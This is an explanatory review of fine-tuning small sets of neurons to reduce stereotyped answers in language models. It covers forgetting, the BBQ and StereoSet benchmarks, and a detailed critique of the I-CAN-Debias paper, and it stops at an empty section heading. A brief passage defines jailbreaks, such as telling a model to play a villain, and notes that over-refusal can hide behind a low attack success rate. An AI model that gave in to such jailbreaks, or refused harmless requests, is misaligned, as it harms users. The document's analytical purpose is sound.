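# Fine-tuning a small set of neurons to make language models fairer without losing general ability

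## Neurons, fine-tuning, forgetting and how fairness is measured

Large language models are neural networks that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in large collections of writing. Much of that writing contains stereotypes, and a model trained on it tends to reproduce them. Developers can reduce the problem by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on examples of the answers they want. A known drawback is that the model may get worse at tasks the new examples don't cover, such as school science or arithmetic.

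One proposed remedy is to find the few "neurons" most involved in the behaviour, train only those, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The main experiment of this kind on fairness is I-CAN-Debias, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe in *I Can Debias* (2026). The most similar experiments deal with refusal, the trained habit of turning down harmful requests. To judge this work, readers need to know what a neuron is (researchers use the word in different ways), what it means to train one, and how researchers measure fairness and lost ability.

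### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector it receives rather than replacing the vector, so information accumulates from one layer to the next.

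Attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the results are that token's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what sort of information a position has to offer, and the value is the content itself. Take the sentence "The nurse put down the chart because she was tired". At "she", the query may match the key at "nurse" closely, and then much of the value at "nurse" flows into the vector for "she". With the token vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix H, the computation is:

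attention(H) = softmax( (H W_Q)(H W_K)ᵀ / √d_k ) · (H W_V)

The first product compares queries with keys to produce scores. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The model then uses these weights to average the values. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs.

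The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, a paper on refusal, write the version common in recent models as:

FFN(x) = [ σ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up) ] W_down

Here W_gate and W_up each map the token's vector x to a longer one. The nonlinear function σ is applied to the gate's output, and ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each entry passes through. W_down then maps the result back to the original length. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), these layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's weights. The paper found that they work somewhat like a lookup memory, in which a pattern in the text makes certain next words more likely.

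### Two meanings of "neuron"

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix in the model. Zhang and colleagues count only columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V as neurons, so all their neurons are in the attention mechanism.

If token vectors have 4,096 entries, a column of W_Q holds 4,096 weights, and multiplying a token's vector by that column gives one entry of the query. A neuron in this sense is the set of weights that produces one entry of an intermediate vector. Changing a column of W_Q alters what a position matches with, while changing a column of W_V alters the content that is passed on after a match.

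Behrouzi and colleagues use "neuron" differently, to mean one coordinate of the long vector in the middle of the feed-forward part. This coordinate is an activation, so its value changes with every text, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. Coordinate 17, for example, depends on column 17 of W_gate and column 17 of W_up, and it affects the output only through row 17 of W_down. One feed-forward neuron therefore corresponds to three neurons of the row-or-column kind. It is clearest to use "neuron" for the row or column and "feed-forward neuron" for the coordinate. Because the definitions differ, "half a percent of neurons" in one paper may be a quite different amount of the network from the same percentage in another.

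### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and neuron tuning

All three methods start from the same loop. The model answers a training example, and a loss function measures how far the answer is from the wanted one. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

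The learning rate sets the size of the step. Full fine-tuning applies this rule to every weight in the model, and models in this field usually have several billion weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, began as a way of saving memory and storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without keeping a full copy of it for every task. They freeze each original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

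W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can permanently add BA to W₀, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

LoRA trains few numbers, but merging the product BA into an adapted matrix changes practically every weight, because BA generally has a non-zero entry in every position. LoRA does limit the pattern of the changes, which all have to follow a small number of shared directions.

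Neuron tuning limits their location. Most weights stay exactly where they were, and the chosen ones may go anywhere. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, wrote down the general form of the rule for an earlier generation of language models:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask × gradient)

The mask has one entry for each weight, 1 if the weight belongs to the chosen set and 0 if it does not, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Zhao and colleagues do the same thing when they set the gradients of all other neurons to zero. A toy model with four weights, of which only the first is trainable, shows one step at a learning rate of 0.1:

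| Weight | Old value | Gradient | Mask | After full fine-tuning | After neuron tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| w₂ | −0.30 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| w₃ | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| w₄ | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

The fourth weight has the steepest gradient, so full fine-tuning moves it furthest and flips its sign. If some unrelated skill depended on w₄, that skill may now suffer. Neuron tuning keeps w₄ fixed, which avoids this risk but gives up the improvement that moving it would have brought. Xu and colleagues stress that this is different from pruning, because the frozen weights stay in the model and the whole network still computes every answer. The next gradient for w₁ will again depend on all four values. In a real model, the mask makes whole columns or rows trainable, thousands of weights at a time.

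### Catastrophic forgetting and its measurement

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that fitting the new data can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. Training only a few parameters, as LoRA does, does not always prevent this. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found forgetting under LoRA.

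The standard check is simple. Researchers give the model a general test before fine-tuning, give it the same test afterwards, and compare. Three tests recur in the work on neuron tuning:

- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, with 14,042 questions in its test set.
- ARC consists of 7,787 school science questions, divided into an easy set and a harder "challenge" set.
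- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words, and the model has to produce the answer itself.

Low multiple-choice scores can overstate how much ability a model has kept. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25%. A model that falls from 65% to 30% has therefore lost nearly all the ability the test can measure, even though 30% is almost half its old score.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, have a more basic objection to comparing averages. Learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another, yet the two cancel out in an average. They therefore compare answers question by question, counting those that flip from right to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that flip from wrong to right. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% could mean that 10% of the answers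 became wrong and none improved, or that 15% became wrong while 5% improved.

They also correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it gets 20% of questions wrong on a four-option test before training, it probably guessed a third as many correctly, or about 6.7%. If it gets 30% wrong after training, about 2% of all questions (0.067 × 0.30) would be expected to flip from right to wrong by chance. So if 15% flipped from right to wrong, about 13% is forgetting beyond chance.

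Even a real drop does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that may answer a plain question about a US president and then continue with computer code, which makes the answer hard for the scorer to find. Part of what such a model has lost is the ability to give an answer in the expected form. That is still a loss for users, but a different prompt might undo it.

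Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both report accuracy on whole tests, not whether the answers to individual questions changed. When either group describes general ability as preserved, its evidence is that the scores held up, which doesn't show that nothing was forgotten.

### Fairness in a narrow sense

In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They distinguish representational harms, such as stereotyping and derogatory language, from allocational harms, such as discrimination in hiring or lending. A common formal standard, group fairness, requires that a measured outcome, such as accuracy, differ between any two groups by no more than a small amount.

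The neuron-tuning experiments on fairness mostly test whether a model avoids answering from stereotypes, which is much narrower than fairness. A model could do this perfectly and still rank job applications unfairly. "Debiased" has a similarly limited meaning in this literature. Gallegos and colleagues use it for the result of any bias-reduction technique, regardless of how well the technique worked.

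The main test is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *BBQ*. They wrote 325 question templates by hand, each aimed at a stereotype with a documented record of harm, in nine categories such as age, religion and disability, plus two that combine categories. Filling in the templates gives 58,492 questions, each with three possible answers. Every item comes in two forms. An ambiguous text mentions two people and does not settle the question. A disambiguated text adds the facts that do settle it. An invented item in the same style might ask "Who struggled with the camera?" and offer the retired bus driver, the student or "can't tell":

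| Form | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A retired bus driver and a student both signed up for the photography course. | Can't tell |
| Disambiguated | A retired bus driver and a student both signed up for the photography course. The student could not find the settings menu and asked for help twice, while the driver had adjusted everything before class began. | The student |

A model that chooses the driver on the ambiguous form is relying on the stereotype that older people are bad with technology. The same choice is worse on the disambiguated form, because it contradicts the text. BBQ also includes the reverse question, here "Who found the camera easy to use?". A model that picks the driver for both questions tends to favour that label in general, which is a different fault from relying on the stereotype.

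A model's score on either form means little without its score on the other. A model that always answers "can't tell" scores 100% on the ambiguous form without understanding anything. The disambiguated form catches this because "can't tell" is never the right answer there, so the same model scores 0%. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 0% on the ambiguous form and about 50% on the disambiguated one, because Parrish and colleagues balanced the items so that the facts agree with the stereotype half the time.

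Over-refusal means declining to answer when a legitimate answer is available. It is the typical failure of fairness training, because a few thousand examples whose right answer is "can't tell" can easily teach a model to give that answer everywhere.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes follow stereotypes or go against them, so BBQ includes a bias score. The score is twice the share of answers that fit the stereotype, excluding "can't tell" answers, minus one. It ranges from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (every answer fits it). For ambiguous questions, the score is then multiplied by the error rate, because biased answers do more harm the more often they occur. If a model answers "can't tell" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 30 of the other 40, its score is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5 before scaling and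 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, after. Zhang and colleagues instead report plain accuracy, which counts a wrong answer to an ambiguous question the same whether it follows the stereotype or goes against it.

Parrish and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove that a model is unbiased, because most categories use only 25 templates and all the stereotypes come from English-speaking US culture.

### Attacks

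A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its trained restrictions, for example by telling it to play a villain. Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce the unwanted output. A lower rate is better, although Zhang and colleagues report 100% minus the rate for one of their tests, so higher scores are better there. To decide whether an attack succeeded, Zhao and colleagues search the output for keywords, which takes little work and is repeatable but is cruder than having a person read it.

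The attack success rate has the same weakness as ambiguous BBQ. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has a rate of zero. A low rate is a good result only if there is also evidence that the model still answers harmless questions.

### Why train so little?

Neuron tuning changes fewer weights in the hope of doing less unintended damage to the model. Xu and colleagues argued in 2021 that keeping the rest of the network at its original values helps a model keep its general ability, and Behrouzi and colleagues give much the same reason for updating only neurons associated with refusal.

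This hope is reasonable, but it rests on two assumptions that could fail. The behaviour has to depend on a small set of neurons that researchers can find, and those neurons must do little else. Training only a few weights also does not guarantee a small change. In the toy example, w₁ moved by 0.2 in one step, and the mask does not stop it from moving much further over a thousand steps.

Any experiment with the method should measure how much the target behaviour improves, how much general ability the model keeps compared with full fine-tuning or LoRA, and whether the improvement holds on attacks and tests unlike the training data. Researchers call these last tests out-of-distribution tests.

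BBQ shows why it matters to use tests that differ from the training data. Each template produces an average of about 175 questions, many differing only in a label or in the order of the two people. If researchers split the questions at random into training and test sets, close variants of the same question will appear in both. A model can then score very well on the test set by learning the patterns of BBQ questions.

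## Fairness training and forgetting in BERT-sized models

Much of the early evidence that fairness training can make a language model forget comes from studies of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 small, which each have 110 to 125 million weights. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in words hidden from a sentence, while GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word. Developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT or RoBERTa for each task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

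A common way to make such a model fairer was counterfactual data augmentation. Researchers took ordinary text, added a copy with the gendered words swapped, and trained the model further on both. For example, they would add "The plumber said she was late" to match "The plumber said he was late". They hoped the model would learn to link plumbers equally with both pronouns.

### What the extra training cost

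Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added gender-swapped copies. The resulting dataset was 6.1 gigabytes, compared with the 160 gigabytes on which RoBERTa was pre-trained. They then trained all of RoBERTa's weights on the smaller dataset for 100,000 steps.

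They used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, to measure what the model had lost. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each task before scoring it, so GLUE measures how well a model can still learn tasks. The average score over eight tasks fell from 86.5 to 80.2. Two tasks with small training sets account for almost nine-tenths of that loss. The score fell from 64.1 to 38.9 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, and from 78.4 to 60.2 on RTE, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. Scores barely changed on tasks with plenty of training examples.

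Their alternative, GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt), freezes all of RoBERTa and trains a new embedding (the vector that represents a word at the model's input) for each of 303 professions. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so GEEP trains about 233,000 in total, or 0.2% of the model. The embeddings start from random values, so the new vector for "nurse" doesn't inherit any gender information from the old one. Fatemi and colleagues call these vectors prompts, although users don't type them.

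The fairness test was Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model has to decide whether a pronoun refers to the person whose profession is mentioned or to somebody else. Random guessing is right about 50% of the time, and a model that relies on stereotypes about who does which job will often choose wrongly.

| Model | Training steps | Winogender accuracy | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 0 | 50.9 | 86.5 |
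| All weights trained | 20,000 | 51.6 | 82.7 |
| All weights trained | 100,000 | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| GEEP | 20,000 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| GEEP | 100,000 | 64.5 | 83.3 |

GEEP did better on both measures, but it did not prevent forgetting. Although it changed only the profession vectors, it had lost 3.2 points on GLUE by the end of training because it discarded the old vectors and learned new ones from a narrow set of sentences. The last 80,000 steps raised the Winogender score by 0.2 points and lowered GLUE by 2.6, so the stopping point mattered nearly as much as which parameters were frozen.

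Two control runs help explain the loss. When Fatemi and colleagues added the new profession vectors but also trained all the other weights, the GLUE score was 80.4, so the benefit came from freezing those weights and not from the extra vectors. When they trained all the weights on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any genders, GLUE still fell to 81.4. About five of the six points lost therefore came from long training on a small slice of text, not from gender balancing.

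Shorter training costs much less. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, trained RoBERTa on gender-swapped Wikipedia text for only 2,000 steps, and its GLUE average went from 81.28 to 80.97. (They included a ninth task, so their averages are not comparable with those in the table.)

### Training less of the network

Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, froze over 99% of GPT-2 small's parameters. In their best version, they trained only 0.66% of the model: the layer-norm weights, which rescale the vectors inside each layer, and the position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. The training set had just 3,680 sentences, some from WinoBias, which describes professions with male and female pronouns equally often, and the rest from CrowS-Pairs,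 which matches each stereotyped sentence with a near-copy about a different group.

They tested the result on StereoSet, where each item is a sentence with a gap and three possible fillers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped filler a higher probability than the opposite one, so 50 is ideal. The language-modelling score is the percentage on which it gives a meaningful filler a higher probability than the nonsensical one, so 100 is ideal.

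| GPT-2 small | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.93 | 91.11 |
| 0.66% of weights trained | 61.04 | 92.31 |
| All weights trained | 61.41 | 91.22 |

The gain is under one point, and the scores varied by about half a point between runs. On the race items, the stereotype score got slightly worse, from 60.35 to 61.38. Gira and colleagues conclude that their method resists catastrophic forgetting, but by their own measure full fine-tuning showed no forgetting either. They did show that training a very small part of the model is enough to match full fine-tuning on this test.

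Their measure may also not have been sensitive enough. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained GPT-2 on far more text, a fifth of a gender-swapped Wikipedia, and also measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Full fine-tuning raised the perplexity from 29.7 to 81.8, but the StereoSet language-modelling score fell only from 91.0 to 90.2, which on its own would suggest that the model had lost almost nothing.

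The same experiment is better evidence for training only a few weights. Xie and Lukasiewicz also tried adapters, small trainable modules inserted into the frozen model, with less than 0.3% as many weights as the model itself. With adapters, perplexity rose only to 35.3, and the stereotype score fell to 60.3, compared with 61.9 under full fine-tuning. The advantage was much smaller on BERT, and adapters and similar methods worked less well against racial and religious bias than against gender bias.

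Research on image recognition gives a different reason to train only a small part of a network. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to tell whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. They wanted similar error rates for men and women, although blond men appear in only 1% of the photographs. When they trained the whole network with a penalty for unequal error rates, the gap between men and women vanished on the training photographs but was 0.499 on new ones. The network had overfitted, meaning it met the fairness requirement only on examples it had already seen.

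They then trained a network in the ordinary way, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer with the penalty on a balanced set of 6,276 photographs. The gap on new photographs fell to 0.107, and accuracy was 89.2% instead of 91.4%. Part of the improvement came from balancing the data, since retraining the last layer on balanced photographs without the penalty reduced the gap to 0.207. Training almost any other single block of layers also prevented the overfitting, and an early block usually worked best. The experiment could not test forgetting because the network had only one task.

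In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which weights to train by their place in the architecture or, in GEEP's case, by the words they represent. They did not look for the weights that produce the bias.

### How forgetting can look like fairness

Meade and colleagues pointed out that a model that chooses at random gets a perfect StereoSet stereotype score of 50, because it picks the stereotyped filler half the time, even though it is useless as a language model. A fall towards 50 may therefore mean that a model has become either fairer or worse at modelling language. In their tests, gender-swapped training improved the stereotype score of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, from 59.9 to 55.9, but its language-modelling score dropped from 89.8 to 77.1.

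Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They trained copies of BERT on three sets of news text, normally with 10,000 samples each:

- text with gendered words, all of them swapped, which is the usual fairness training
- text with gendered words left as they were, stereotypes included
- text with no gendered words at all

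They used the StereoSet stereotype score to track the loss of stereotypes, which they call selective forgetting, and perplexity to track overall forgetting. They measured performance on a downstream task with SST, the part of GLUE that tests whether a model can recognise positive and negative sentiment.

Training on text without gendered words also brought BERT's stereotype score to 50, as the swapped text did. Because that text contains no information about gender, Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting by itself can lower a stereotype score. Even the unswapped, stereotyped text lowered it. Swapping did contribute something, because the score settled at 50 with swapped text, whereas text without gendered words tended to push BERT past 50 and into reversed stereotypes. A model that was only losing information should drift towards 50 and stay there, so forgetting may not be the full explanation.

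Swapped and unswapped text raised perplexity, the measure of overall forgetting, by about the same amount. Text without gendered words raised it more, especially in larger quantities. Performance on SST fell as perplexity rose, regardless of how the stereotype score had changed. This fits the control experiment by Fatemi and colleagues, in which most of the damage appeared without gender-swapping.

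Before 2025, researchers had mostly treated forgetting as a side effect they could reduce while keeping the fairness gain. Liu and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing so. They first mixed ordinary text into the fairness data to help the model retain general language. The stereotype score stayed satisfactory, but perplexity and SST got worse as they added more ordinary text. They then penalized any change in the model's predicted probabilities, at three strengths. In BERT, the penalty made little difference to perplexity or SST. In Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion weights, it limited the forgetting, though perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. It also stopped the model from becoming fair.

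Their explanation is that swapping changes one word while the model trains on the whole sentence. If a sentence about a cardiologist also contains the phrase "give us a call this afternoon", the model may learn to connect "she" with that phrase too. To test this, they measured how close neutral phrases such as "pay with cash" are to "he" and "she" in BERT's internal vectors, and found that fairness training reduced this closeness. This shows that the training changes how BERT represents neutral phrases, but it is weak evidence of harm, because they would expect successful fairness training to have the same effect.

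The negative result on remedies also has limits. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained intensively, with up to 400 passes through the data, and used only one later task. The kind of added text may matter as well as the amount. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that more varied and natural gender-swapped text preserved language modelling better than ordinary swapping did.

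A better bias score can partly reflect lost knowledge, so researchers need to measure bias and ability on the same model. This problem also affects methods other than fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a weight-editing method called BiasEdit greatly improved bias scores, while language-modelling scores fell in every model tested. A stricter check is to train a second copy of the model on the same amount of text without gendered words. Only improvement beyond that copy's can count as an effect of the fairness examples.

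### What does not carry over to current models

The size of these losses is a poor guide to how much ability today's instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, lose in fairness training. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that three kinds of fairness training hardly changed such models' scores on tests of understanding, reasoning and truthfulness, but a method that edits the weights directly lowered them. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found no significant loss on MMLU after fairness training of LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes. Llama-3.2-1B also behaved differently from BERT in the 2025 experiments, with little difference between the three kinds of text. BERT itself does not always lose much ability. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), its GLUE average was 0.82 both before and after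 fairness training.

GLUE belongs to an older way of using models, in which a model is fine-tuned for each task. Meade and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning lets the model relearn what fairness training had removed, which would hide some of the damage. Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* that fine-tuning a debiased BERT on later tasks can also bring the bias back. Researchers usually test an instruction-tuned model by asking it questions, without this fine-tuning, so a lost ability is more likely to show up.

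A model can also appear fair on StereoSet and BBQ for different wrong reasons. One that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score on StereoSet, but it answers only about a third of BBQ's questions correctly, both ambiguous and disambiguated. Its BBQ bias score would still be close to zero, so that score should be reported alongside accuracy. A bigger danger on BBQ is over-refusal, where a model answers "can't tell" even when the context gives the answer. The StereoSet experiments could not have revealed this because StereoSet has no "can't tell" option.

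## I-CAN-Debias: finding the neurons behind unbiased answers

Zhang and colleagues look for the weights behind unbiased answers, not biased ones. Current models can often avoid stereotyped answers without further training, especially when the prompt asks for an unbiased answer. Zhang and colleagues call this ability self-debiasing, though the same models give stereotyped answers at other times.

The search method, I-CAN-Identify, covers only the columns of the attention matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. Earlier studies had suggested that attention is a main carrier of social bias and that the feed-forward layers store facts. In Llama-3-8B, one of the three models tested, each of the 32 layers has 4,096 query neurons, 1,024 key neurons and 1,024 value neurons. This gives about 197,000 candidates, which hold roughly a tenth of the model's weights. The method can't show whether feed-forward neurons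 matter just as much, because it never examines them.

### From answers to a score for each neuron

The search starts with the model's own answers to ambiguous BBQ questions in six categories: age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation. For each category, Zhang and colleagues take ten questions where the model gave the stereotyped answer and ten where it gave the unbiased one, which for these questions is always some form of "can't tell". All twenty questions invite a stereotype, so the two groups differ in how the model answered, not in whether a person would call the question sensitive.

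They then measure how much each neuron matters on each question. They run the model normally and record the vector that comes out of the neuron's layer. Next they deactivate the neuron by setting its weights to zero, run the model again and record the new vector. The neuron's response is the straight-line distance between the two:

response = ‖ output without the neuron − output with the neuron ‖

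Zhao and colleagues had used the same measure to look for safety neurons. It captures how far the layer's output moves but not in which direction. A neuron that pushes the model towards a stereotype and one that pushes it away from one could therefore have identical responses.

Each neuron now has twenty responses, ten from when the model succeeds and ten from when it fails. Zhang and colleagues reason that a neuron involved in self-debiasing should respond similarly across the successes, similarly across the failures, and differently between the two. Their CAN-Score is meant to distinguish such neurons from ones that respond strongly to every question, which may simply be doing general language work.

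To compute it, take one response and call it the anchor. Let w be its average distance from the other nine responses in its own group, and b its average distance from the ten responses in the opposite group. As printed, the anchor contributes:

−log( e^(w/τ) / (e^(w/τ) + e^(b/τ)) ) = log( 1 + e^((b − w)/τ) )

The temperature τ controls how sharply the score changes with the gap between b and w. The score averages this quantity over the ten anchors in each group and then averages the two groups, so that both outcomes count equally. Zhang and colleagues select the neurons with the lowest scores.

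### The sign of the score

That last step does not fit the formula. When a neuron separates the two outcomes well, b is much larger than w, and the printed expression is large. Two invented neurons show the problem, with only two responses per outcome to keep the arithmetic short and a temperature of 0.5:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses when the answer was unbiased | 0.9, 1.1 | 2.0, 3.0 |
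| Responses when the answer was biased | 0.3, 0.5 | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Average distance within a group | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average distance between groups | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Score as printed | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Score with the sign of the distances reversed | 0.38 | 1.06 |

Neuron A's first response, 0.9, is 0.2 from its partner and an average of 0.5 from the two biased responses. The difference between these distances is 0.3, which divided by 0.5 gives 0.6, and log(1 + e^0.6) is 1.04. The same calculation gives 1.31 for the response of 1.1. The two biased responses give the same two values, so the average for neuron A is 1.18. For neuron B, each unbiased response gives 0.31 and each biased response gives 0.60, so the average is 0.46.

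The method should find neuron A, since its response alone shows whether the model resisted the stereotype. Neuron B responds more strongly, but about equally in both cases. Yet choosing the neuron with the lowest printed score selects B. A neuron for which b and w are always equal scores log 2, or about 0.69, and neurons that separate the two cases well all score higher.

The October 2026 version of the paper still defines the score with average absolute distances and still states that lower is better. In an earlier version, Zhang and colleagues called the method COCO and described the quantity inside the exponentials as "a similarity or inverse-distance function". The formula works with that description, because similarity is high where distance is low, which reverses the sign and makes a low score indicate good separation. They probably made a notation error when they wrote out the distance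 in full.

The paper links to a public code repository, and only the code can show which version was used to select the neurons. The experimental results can't show this, because deactivating a neuron like B, which has large responses, might also do a lot of damage. If the code follows the printed formula, the deactivation results would still be valid measurements, but the neurons deactivated would not be the ones the theory describes.

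Even with the sign corrected, twenty questions are few for so many candidates. If a neuron's responses had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that all ten in one group would exceed all ten in the other, in either direction, would be about 1 in 92,000, so we would expect only about two such neurons among the 197,000. A more serious problem is that the biased and unbiased answers come from different questions. If most of the biased answers about age came from questions on technology and most of the unbiased ones from questions on driving, a neuron that responds to words about technology would separate the groups without having anything to do with fairness. The score can therefore only identify candidate neurons, and showing that they affect the answers requires deactivating them.

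### Deactivating the selected neurons

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. They compared their selection with four others:

- random neurons, drawn to match the CAN selection's spread over layers and over the three matrices
- the neurons with the largest weights, measured by the norm (length) of each column
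- the neurons with the most consistently large responses to biased questions, which is the method of Zhao and colleagues
- the neurons with the largest difference in response between biased and unbiased answers, ignoring how much the responses vary within each group

The figures are the percentage of ambiguous test questions that the model answered correctly, that is, with "can't tell", averaged over the six categories.

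| Neurons deactivated | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.87 | 66.57 | 76.40 |
| Random | 63.04 | 59.88 | 68.50 |
| Largest norm | 60.89 | 34.85 | 21.04 |
| Largest response | 12.15 | 12.04 | 40.56 |
| Largest difference | 6.99 | 8.21 | 18.18 |
| CAN-Score | 4.74 | 2.28 | 2.66 |

Deactivating random neurons removed an average of about 10% of each model's original score, but the effect varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on age by 7% and lowered it on nationality by 32%. Even the 32% drop was much smaller than the effect of deactivating the neurons selected by CAN, which removed between 93% and 97% of the original score.

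The selected neurons clearly matter for these answers. A model answering at random would pick "can't tell" about a third of the time, as would a model that always chose the same letter, if the letter for "can't tell" varies. With the selected neurons deactivated, the models scored far lower, at 2% to 5%, so they were still answering but systematically avoiding the correct option.

The results give less support to the particular form of the CAN-Score. Choosing neurons by the simple difference between the two groups did nearly as well in Mistral-7B, and slightly better on age and sexual orientation. Some of these gaps amount to very few questions. The sexual-orientation test set has about 86 items, so one answer changes the score by more than a percentage point. The CAN-Score had a large advantage, of more than 15 points, only in Llama-3.1-8B. The search for good settings also favored the CAN-Score,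 because it has a temperature to adjust and the other selectors don't.

For each category, Zhang and colleagues tried five temperatures and fifteen values of a cut-off, which is apparently the share of neurons to select, from 0.2% to 3%. They kept whichever of the 75 combinations reduced accuracy the most, as long as over 90% of the model's outputs were still a valid A, B or C. The table's figures therefore show the damage from the most harmful setting, not a typical one. The search used a development set and the table comes from separate test questions, so the result is not just luck in the search. The result also doesn't seem to depend on such a fine search, because the earlier version of the paper tried only twenty combinations and accuracy still fell by more than 90% in all three models.

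Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a biased-response rate above 95%. That figure matches 100 minus the accuracy, and it overstates what they measured. Some wrong answers may go against the stereotype, and others may be invalid, since the search allowed up to 10% invalid answers. The accuracy shows that the models nearly stopped answering "can't tell", but it doesn't measure what share of their new answers followed a stereotype.

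### Damage to other abilities

Deactivating the neurons also lowered scores on other tasks by 32.7% on average. The effect on ambiguous BBQ was about three times as large, so the neurons matter more for some tasks than for others. But the loss on other tasks makes it unlikely that they serve only fairness.

The comparison also overstates how specific the neurons are. A model that avoids "can't tell" can fall to zero on ambiguous BBQ questions, whereas lucky guesses keep its score on a multiple-choice exam above zero. The search did not penalise damage to other abilities. It maximised the fall in the BBQ score and required only that the model keep producing valid letters, so it would have passed over a setting that did slightly less harm on BBQ and much less elsewhere.

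One could measure specificity properly by choosing the neurons that lower the BBQ score most while leaving other scores within, say, two points of the original. The size of the BBQ drop would show how much the behaviour depends on neurons that do little else, which are the kind that neuron tuning needs.

### Location and transfer between categories

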